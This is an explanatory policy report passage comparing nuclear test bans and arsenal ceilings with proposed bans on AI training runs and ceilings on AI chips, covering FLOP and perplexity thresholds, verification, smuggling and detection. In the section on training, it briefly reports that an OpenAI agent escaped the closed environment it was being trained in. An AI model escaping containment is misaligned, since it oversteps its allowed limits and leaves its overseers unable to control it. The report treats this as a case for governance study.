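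| Outsiders mattered less to tests | Well for the INF Treaty and the failure to replace New START | Washington and Moscow agree on a new ceiling while China's arsenal keeps growing |
| No expiry date forced a renewal | Partly, since it explains when New START ended | Hostile governments repeatedly renew a ceiling with an end date |
| Public opposition was stronger | Partly, since it helped some halts to begin | The United States tests and meets little protest at home or among its allies |
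| Leading states froze their lead | Mostly as a form of cheap compliance | The United States tests even though it expects China to follow |
| A norm restrained governments | Plausibly, but its separate effect is hard to measure | A major power claims a right to test, and most others accept it |

An American test is probably the most likely of these events to happen soon, given President Trump's order. Since his officials say the arsenal does not need one, a large explosion would show that easy compliance is not enough to preserve a ban when a president has political reasons to break it. The Russian and Chinese responses would be just as informative. If both countries refrained from testing despite having an excuse, easy compliance or a strong norm would look like a better explanation for their behavior than for that of the United States.

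## Bans on AI training runs

An event ban seems to suit large AI training runs, which have a beginning and an end, but it would probably be harder to sustain than the halt in nuclear testing. That halt has lasted largely because the leading powers could manage without large tests and could not have hidden them. AI companies cannot yet manage without training, and a training run produces no seismic waves for monitors to detect.

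### What the proposals would forbid

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A lower cap of 10<sup>23</sup> would apply to post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

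These limits are strict enough that the treaty would have forbidden training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Companies could keep using the models they already had. The halt would last until governments considered the danger past, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

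Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill on 3 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had written safety rules, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the summary compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill has not become law.

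The summary defines superintelligence by what a system can do and gives no FLOP figure. A system would qualify if it matched or exceeded people across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition is closer to what people fear than a count of operations is, but a developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do until it is trained. The first part of the definition may also cover existing products. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day of the announcement, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

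OpenAI has proposed a different measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for shared limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. If p is the probability the model gives to each correct word, the loss L is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>. A model that always gave the correct word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower one. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

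Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without those details, the proposal is more like a moratorium than a treaty.

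Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes his argument that a limit would encourage companies to rely more on that stage, which has its own safety problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

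A company could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

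### Thresholds that only trigger duties

Laws already use FLOP thresholds, but only to decide which developers have extra duties, not to ban training runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53, whose threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

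Mistakes in such a threshold do fairly little harm. If it is too low, developers have to report some harmless models, and if it is too high, some powerful ones go unreported. Anthropic has supported lowering the threshold for large developers to 10<sup>25</sup> operations since June 2026, although it expects the change to affect it more than most of its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A company can more easily support a lower threshold when crossing it only means more reporting. If crossing it were a crime, the same company would have good reason to argue for a higher threshold and to count its operations in whatever way gave the lowest total.

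### How a fixed cap loosens

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability falls r-fold each year, then after t years a fixed cap of C FLOP allows models that would have taken C × r<sup>t</sup> FLOP at the start. Scher and colleagues use an r of 3, from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. This r measures the fall in the number of training operations, not the fall in the price of using AI, which also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers.

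The table applies this to the draft treaty's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, on the assumption that research continues. The last two columns show how much easier it would become to match a model that needed the full 10<sup>24</sup> at the start. They use 16 H100s, the most computing power that the draft would let anyone keep outside monitored buildings, at 40 per cent of their peak speed:

| Years after the cap | What the cap allows, in FLOP at the starting year's efficiency (r = 3) | The same if r were 10 | FLOP needed to match the original model (r = 3) | Time needed on 16 H100s |
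|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 5 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 20 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 200 days |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 67 days |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>28</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 22 days |
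| 5 | 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>29</sup> | 4.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 7 days |

At r = 3, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the cap after about 15 months. After five years, anyone with about half a million dollars' worth of chips, at 2025 prices, could take a week to train a model as capable as the cap was originally meant to allow. The run would use less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so it would not need approval.

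The true r may now be higher than 3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This does not give a new value for r, because larger runs also reduce the loss, but it suggests that an estimate from 2024 is out of date. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

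Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. SB 53, which California passed only in 2025, would therefore miss some of the strongest models if it relied on that threshold alone. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, because the figure includes post-training. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>. That is quite possible, but it helps a ban only if the dangerous models are always the largest.

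Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into better training methods too. They think such a ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Banning research would make the treaty much more intrusive than the nuclear test ban, which left weapons research legal.

Governments could instead lower the cap every year, but they would have to agree on how fast, and the right rate would depend on research that companies keep secret. Unlike the zero-yield standard, which has needed no adjustment in thirty years, a FLOP cap would need repeated renegotiation. It would therefore share the weakness that ended New START, even though it is an event ban.

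### Whether outsiders could detect a run

A very large training run needs a large building and a lot of electricity. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP over 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, which with their servers and cooling draw roughly 40 megawatts. Satellite images could reveal such a data centre, as they revealed the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, but they could not show whether its chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

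A run at the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would be much harder to find. It needs only about 290 H100s for the same 100 days, which would draw about as much power as a few hundred American homes. Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI rules have relied on the huge resources needed for scaling up, because regulators could use them to track who was doing it. The draft's limit is well below that scale, so verification depends on first finding the chips, through sales records, intelligence and inspections, and then giving inspectors physical access to them.

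Even an inspector in the building would have to decide what counts as one run. A company could split the work between several data centres, or train a model up to 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, save it, and continue some months later. A sensible rule would add up all the computing that went into a model, but inspectors would need the model's whole history to check the total. Russia exploited a similar difficulty with the 9M729 missile by carrying out two sets of tests, each of which could have been legal alone.

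Scher and colleagues want monitoring to start by distinguishing the training of new models from the use of existing ones. This is hardest during reinforcement learning, because much of the computing in that stage goes into the model's own attempts at tasks, which it generates in much the same way as it answers customers.

Seismologists can estimate a range for an explosion's yield from their measurements, but it is hard to estimate the size of a training run from the finished model's abilities, because some developers train much more efficiently than others. McCandlish said people generally overestimated how much computing Anthropic used to train Claude.

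Companies could make their own runs more visible. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its computing power and describes plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. This could work well between a company and auditors it trusts, but it would be harder between the United States and China, because inspectors who could verify a run might also learn how to copy it. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring reveals too much, and their explanation applies strongly here.

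### Training makes the product

The United States could give up testing in 1992 because it already had working warheads and plenty of test data, and stockpile stewardship later made up for most of what it lost by not testing. An AI company that stopped training could keep selling its existing models, but its customers would expect better ones, which it makes through training. The testing moratorium of 1958 did not last, and AI developers today are closer to the weapons designers of that time, who still had a great deal to learn, than to those of 1992.

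OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a developer will halt when it is alarmed enough, but outsiders had little way to verify it, and it did not bind OpenAI's rivals.

Several leaders of AI companies have said that they would slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that, on a similar condition, he was "absolutely in favor of trying". Both remarks appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The nuclear powers have made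 similar conditional promises since the 1990s. Those promises are easier to keep because each power can tell whether the others have carried out a large test.

A country that stopped alone would soon lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that Chinese companies would catch up with American ones about six months after a purely American halt. A joint halt would avoid that, but China would have to accept second place for as long as the halt lasted. India objected to the test ban on similar grounds. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead.

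The American government is not seeking such a deal. President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He preferred a voluntary accord with six American companies covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

### Ways around a ban

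A developer under a cap could still improve its models. It could make smaller runs more efficient, or use distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. It could also use more computing power for each question put to a finished model, which often produces better answers without new training.

When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining, the first stage of training, accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of the computing that went into a model, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Rules based on pretraining now often leave out three important methods: distillation, generating training text with AI models, and the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason.

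OpenAI's own figures show that a limit on pretraining could miss much of the progress in AI. Lorica reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on one combined measure of ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If the world had frozen perplexity at GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could still have made most of its progress up to late 2025. A freeze today would restrict more, because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3. Still, Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's models into AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers.

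The nuclear record suggests that such loopholes help a limit survive. The 1963 treaty lasted because it let weapons designers continue testing underground, and a perplexity limit might last because it let AI developers continue with reinforcement learning. But the 1963 treaty did some good even though weapons development went on, because it stopped most explosions in the air, which were themselves harmful. A training run does no comparable damage. A ban on training runs is meant to prevent what the finished model could do, so it fails if developers can produce an equally capable model another way.

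A ban that left research legal would also let unused progress build up. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could keep discovering better methods during a freeze, then apply them all at once if it broke the rules or the rules were relaxed. The Soviet Union did something similar with its burst of tests in 1961. Anyone who expected a rival to do this would have a reason to abandon the ban first. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, because it would give people more time and companies could strengthen it later. That is a reasonable case for a temporary measure, and they agree that a lasting slowdown would have to restrict more than perplexity.

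### Public concern without fallout

Americans are worried enough about AI to give a ban some political support. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, found that 64 per cent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These figures are close to the 72 per cent who wanted to continue the nuclear test moratorium in 1993. But someone can think AI is developing too fast without supporting a ban on training, and American polls don't measure opinion in China.

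Training an AI model leaves no trace in people's bodies, unlike nuclear testing, whose radioactive fallout reached milk and children's teeth. Most people encounter a model only after its release, and if it then does harm, they are likely to blame the company that sold it or the person who misused it. Companies also rarely announce when a training run begins, whereas protesters at Semipalatinsk could name the place and date of a test.

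A serious accident during training could change this, as the Castle Bravo explosion did for nuclear testing. The escape of OpenAI's agent in September was a milder accident, and it led the company to pause but did not lead a government to act.

The most tangible opposition so far concerns data centres. Voters in nearly 40 American towns sided against them in November 2026, and opponents complained of electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Like fallout, these are visible local harms, but a data centre causes them whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. This anger would therefore more easily support limits on data centres and their chips than a ban on training.

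## Ceilings on AI chips

A ceiling on AI chips would limit how fast a country or company could train models, without forbidding any particular training run. Chips are easier to control than warheads when they leave the factory, because very few factories make them, but harder to control afterwards, because companies buy millions of them a year for ordinary business.

### Proposals and existing rules

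Governments could limit how many chips factories make, how many a country holds, or how many are linked into a cluster to work on the same job. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements. Two, including the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would cap chip production. Two others would limit the speed of a cluster. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets the limit at 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets it at a tenth of that. The policies it compares do not include a ceiling on a country's total stock of chips, which would be the limit most like New START's.

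No chip ceiling is in force anywhere. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but the controls mainly limit how powerful each chip can be, not how many China holds. The United States tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, then loosened them. In December 2025 it announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever cleared for China, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. One government can end these controls at will, so in that respect they resemble a moratorium more than a treaty.

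Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would help the government track where exported chips end up. Sellers would have to check the chips' locations, for example through on-site audits or a signal from the chip. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so a smuggler who knew the date could prepare for them. New START's inspectors, by contrast, came at short notice.

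Companies disclose their computing power voluntarily. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in that time, while its electrical power grew less than tenfold. Electricity use would be easy to meter, but a ceiling on it would allow more computing every year as chips became more efficient.

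### The world's stock of chips

The five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's share of the stock at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter, so the total was also about 20 million H100-equivalents.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added to the stock of AI chips each quarter has been doubling every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. A ceiling set at the end-of-2025 total would now cover less than half of the chips in existence.

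Five American companies (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. About 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use. Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 30 per cent of the world total. Much of the rest serves other cloud customers or runs search engines, advertising and recommendations.

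The supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia designed the chips that provide two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the special memory these chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

### Agreeing on what a chip is worth

New START's negotiators had to decide how many warheads to count for each bomber. Negotiators of a chip ceiling would have to make a similar decision for every new chip model, setting how much it counts toward the ceiling.

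Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents from each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and about half as many on 16-bit numbers. Most chips gain speed from shorter numbers in the same proportion, so the choice of format usually matters little, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips are an exception. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China if Blackwell chips are rated by their 8-bit speed, and 49 times as much if they are rated by their 4-bit speed.

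A chip's performance also depends on more than how fast it does arithmetic. Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, against 2 quadrillion for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, but it moves data to and from its memory only twice as fast. If a treaty let each country own the equivalent of one million B300s, China could own 6.75 million of the Huawei chips if the treaty measured arithmetic, but only 2 million if it measured memory speed. Each measure suits some work better than the other, so the two sides could disagree in good faith about which to use. China would also have reason to ask for more chips because Huawei's software is less mature.

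New chip designs would then upset whatever the negotiators agreed. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reported that 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold while capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold. Each H100-equivalent could therefore do about 77 per cent more of this work than a year earlier, an improvement that a ceiling measured in H100-equivalents would have missed. Epoch AI notes that the unit works better for training, which depends more on arithmetic.

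Chip designers also adapt their products to the rules. Nvidia developed the H20 for China to comply with American export limits. Under a treaty, companies would have the same reason to build chips that score low on the agreed measure but perform well on everything else.

Negotiators might want to exempt chips that can run models but not train them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists several chips designed mainly for running models, but says that more work may be needed to make such chips bad enough at training. Even then, they could do much of the computing in reinforcement learning, which relies heavily on running the model.

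### What outsiders can count

Investigators can use public records to trace most AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to particular companies and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. They expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest.

Finding the chips is harder. Epoch AI's survey of data centres, which looked only for large ones, located 15 per cent of the world's chips. Satellites help most with big sites, because cooling equipment gives these away:

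| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | What a satellite could see | Likely result if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling plant too large for the building | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | Hard to tell from other buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Nothing distinctive |

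The figure of 10,000 is based on one study, by Joshua Clymer, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a country trying to hide a site might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding close to 100,000 would be difficult.

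Even the world total is uncertain. The top of Epoch AI's 90 per cent ranges is typically about twice the bottom. In April 2026 Epoch found that an error in its records had inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. A 5 per cent error in a count of 1,550 warheads would be about 78 warheads.

A treaty could reduce these errors by requiring owners to declare their chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry that would record each chip's owner and location and be updated at every sale, much as New START used identification numbers to track missiles. Inspectors could then check declared chips fairly reliably. They would still have to search for undeclared chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider that search the part of verification most likely to fail.

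### The evidence from smuggling

Smugglers have already moved chips on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American controls by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

The researchers began with indictments and news reports, which alleged that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing. They adjusted this figure for false allegations and undetected cases, assuming that the authorities and journalists had discovered between 10 and 80 per cent of the trade. They made a second estimate from the number of sellers in China and how much each sold. The two middle estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but each has such a wide range that their agreement is weak evidence.

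Two cases show how audits can fail. In March 2026, US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, he and two colleagues allegedly diverted servers to China and used dummy equipment to pass audits. The scheme allegedly involved $2.5 billion worth of servers. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap does not prove that the rest went to China.

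Customs records also support this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

This evidence is discouraging for a ceiling, but it comes from controls that China never accepted, and reselling the chips is legal there. If China agreed to a ceiling and wanted it to last, its police could shut down the resale market, which now operates openly, but the market would help China if it wanted to cheat.

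### New suppliers, growing stocks and private owners

China's missiles helped end the INF Treaty because China could build them without help from the treaty's members. Chips are harder to make than missiles. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. Its main shortage is memory, and if it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made for it that year, it would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. A third country without China's industry would do worse.

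This advantage may not last as long as a ceiling would need to. Huawei developed its own supply chain after American controls cut it off from TSMC, so restrictions can encourage the independent production that later undermines them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for the most advanced chips today, but that a secret factory would become feasible if much weaker chips were enough to do harm.

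Fast growth is a more immediate problem. New START's limit of 1,550 warheads needed no adjustment for fifteen years, partly because neither country planned to deploy many more. Chip buyers want more chips every year, and peak speed per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. A ceiling on the number of chips would therefore have the same flaw as SALT I, which limited launchers while the warheads on them multiplied. A ceiling measured in H100-equivalents would avoid this, but owners would have to retire old chips whenever they bought faster ones.

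A production cap might need less renegotiation, because chips wear out or become obsolete. If factories make P H100-equivalents a year and each chip lasts L years, the stock settles at P × L. Chips probably last three to six years. If they last five, making 4 million a year would hold the stock at 20 million. Repeating Nvidia's output for 2026 every year would hold it at 115 million. Governments would still have to decide who got the chips.

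Chip owners would resist a ceiling, because an AI company that gives up chips loses customers. Chips and computing time account for more than half of spending at the leading AI companies that publish a breakdown. The trade association campaigned against location checks, a much milder rule, which suggests the industry would fight hard against a ceiling.

Private ownership also complicates a national count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, not to the developer that uses them. Current American rules generally allow an American company to rent chips it owns in Malaysia to a Chinese developer. A treaty would have to specify which of the three countries' ceilings those chips counted towards. If it counted only chips on a country's own territory, the developer could get around China's ceiling by renting abroad.

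### A counterpart to missile defence

Missile defence threatened arsenal limits because it could make the agreed number of warheads too small to deter an attack. Better training methods could undermine a chip ceiling in a similar way. Suppose two countries are each allowed 10 million H100-equivalents, and one finds a way to train equally good models with a third of the computing. Its chips could then do as much as 30 million could before, and the other country would want 30 million of its own to keep up.

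The parallel is imperfect, because interceptors weaken an enemy's weapons, whereas better training methods make a country's own chips more useful. Methods would also be harder to limit than interceptors. Satellites could photograph the radars that the ABM Treaty restricted, but a company can keep a training method secret. A government that did not know what its rival had discovered might want extra chips as insurance. It would worry less if methods spread quickly, as they do when researchers publish or change jobs.

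Training across distant sites is a second threat, mainly to limits on clusters. The draft by Scher and colleagues treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a job. Developers who learned to train over slower links could avoid the first two tests by keeping every site small. The third test would still cover them, but to apply it inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

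### How quickly a country could exceed a ceiling

A country that wanted to exceed a chip ceiling would have to make, buy or smuggle more chips, unless it had hidden some in advance. At Huawei's estimated 2026 production rate, China would need almost fourteen months to make a million H100-equivalents. By comparison, American crews could load stored weapons onto bombers within days or weeks.

The delay would be much shorter for a country supplied by Nvidia, whose output reaches a million H100-equivalents about every 16 days. Installing the chips would take further weeks or months. A ceiling would therefore give much more warning if governments had already slowed production, or if inspectors tracked every chip from the factory to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten note that governments could halt production as a last resort, because so few plants are involved. Most of the important plants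 are in Taiwan, so a treaty between the United States and China would depend on inspections there. The two countries disagree about Taiwan more than any other place, because China claims it as its territory.

### How long a training run takes

The time a training run needs is

T = C ÷ (N × s × u)

where C is the size of the run in FLOP, N is the number of chips, s is each chip's peak speed and u is the share of that speed the run actually uses. With s at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second and u at 40 per cent, one million H100s perform 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. They would finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. Smaller stocks take proportionally longer:

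| H100s | Run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 126 |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | 13 |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years | None |

These times assume 16-bit arithmetic. A developer that trained with 8-bit numbers could finish in about half the time.

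A ceiling thus limits how fast a country can train and how much computing it can do in total, but any run is possible given enough time. Very long runs make little sense in practice, because better chips and methods would overtake a model that took eight years to train. However, a ceiling of 100,000 H100s would delay a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by less than a month.

Even that ceiling would be very strict. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly half of them to serve its users. But a national ceiling high enough for ordinary business would leave plenty of chips for large runs. The roughly 850,000 that served OpenAI's users could have completed a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in three and a half days. Civilian chips are like the stored warheads that New START did not limit, because their owner can quickly turn them to the restricted use.

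Counting errors are also large enough to matter. The high and low estimates of chips smuggled into China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough to finish the same run in just over two days if used together. Smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, though, so a government would first have to gather or connect them.

### Adding a cap on training runs

A chip ceiling would only delay the large runs that a cap on training runs would forbid, but it would give inspectors more time to notice a breach of that cap. A developer with a million H100s in one place could finish a forbidden run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP before an inspection team arrived. With 10,000, the run would take ten months, and inspectors who visited every few weeks would have many chances to discover it.

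This makes limits on clusters more useful than national ceilings, because a country could keep millions of chips for its businesses as long as no site had too many. But the limits would require large changes. The largest data centre Epoch AI had identified by mid-2026 had about 700,000 H100-equivalents, seven times Aguirre's limit and seventy times the one in *A Narrow Path*. The size of the largest data centre has been doubling every seven months.

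Both proposals combine their speed limits with a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP on a single run. If the speed limits refer to peak speed and clusters run at 40 per cent of it, a cluster at Aguirre's limit would take about ten months to reach the cap, so both rules would constrain developers. A cluster at the limit in *A Narrow Path* would take about eight years. It could perform only about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year, so the speed limit would be the main constraint, and the cap would mainly stop developers from getting around it by combining clusters or continuing a run for years.

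A combined scheme would still constrain developers less as training methods improved, and inspectors would need to check both the number of chips and what they were computing. But it would be less fragile than either rule alone. A developer with a few thousand hidden chips could not finish a very large run quickly, and one that lied about its work at a declared site would need months to finish. Inspectors could cut the site's power before then if governments had agreed in advance to allow it.
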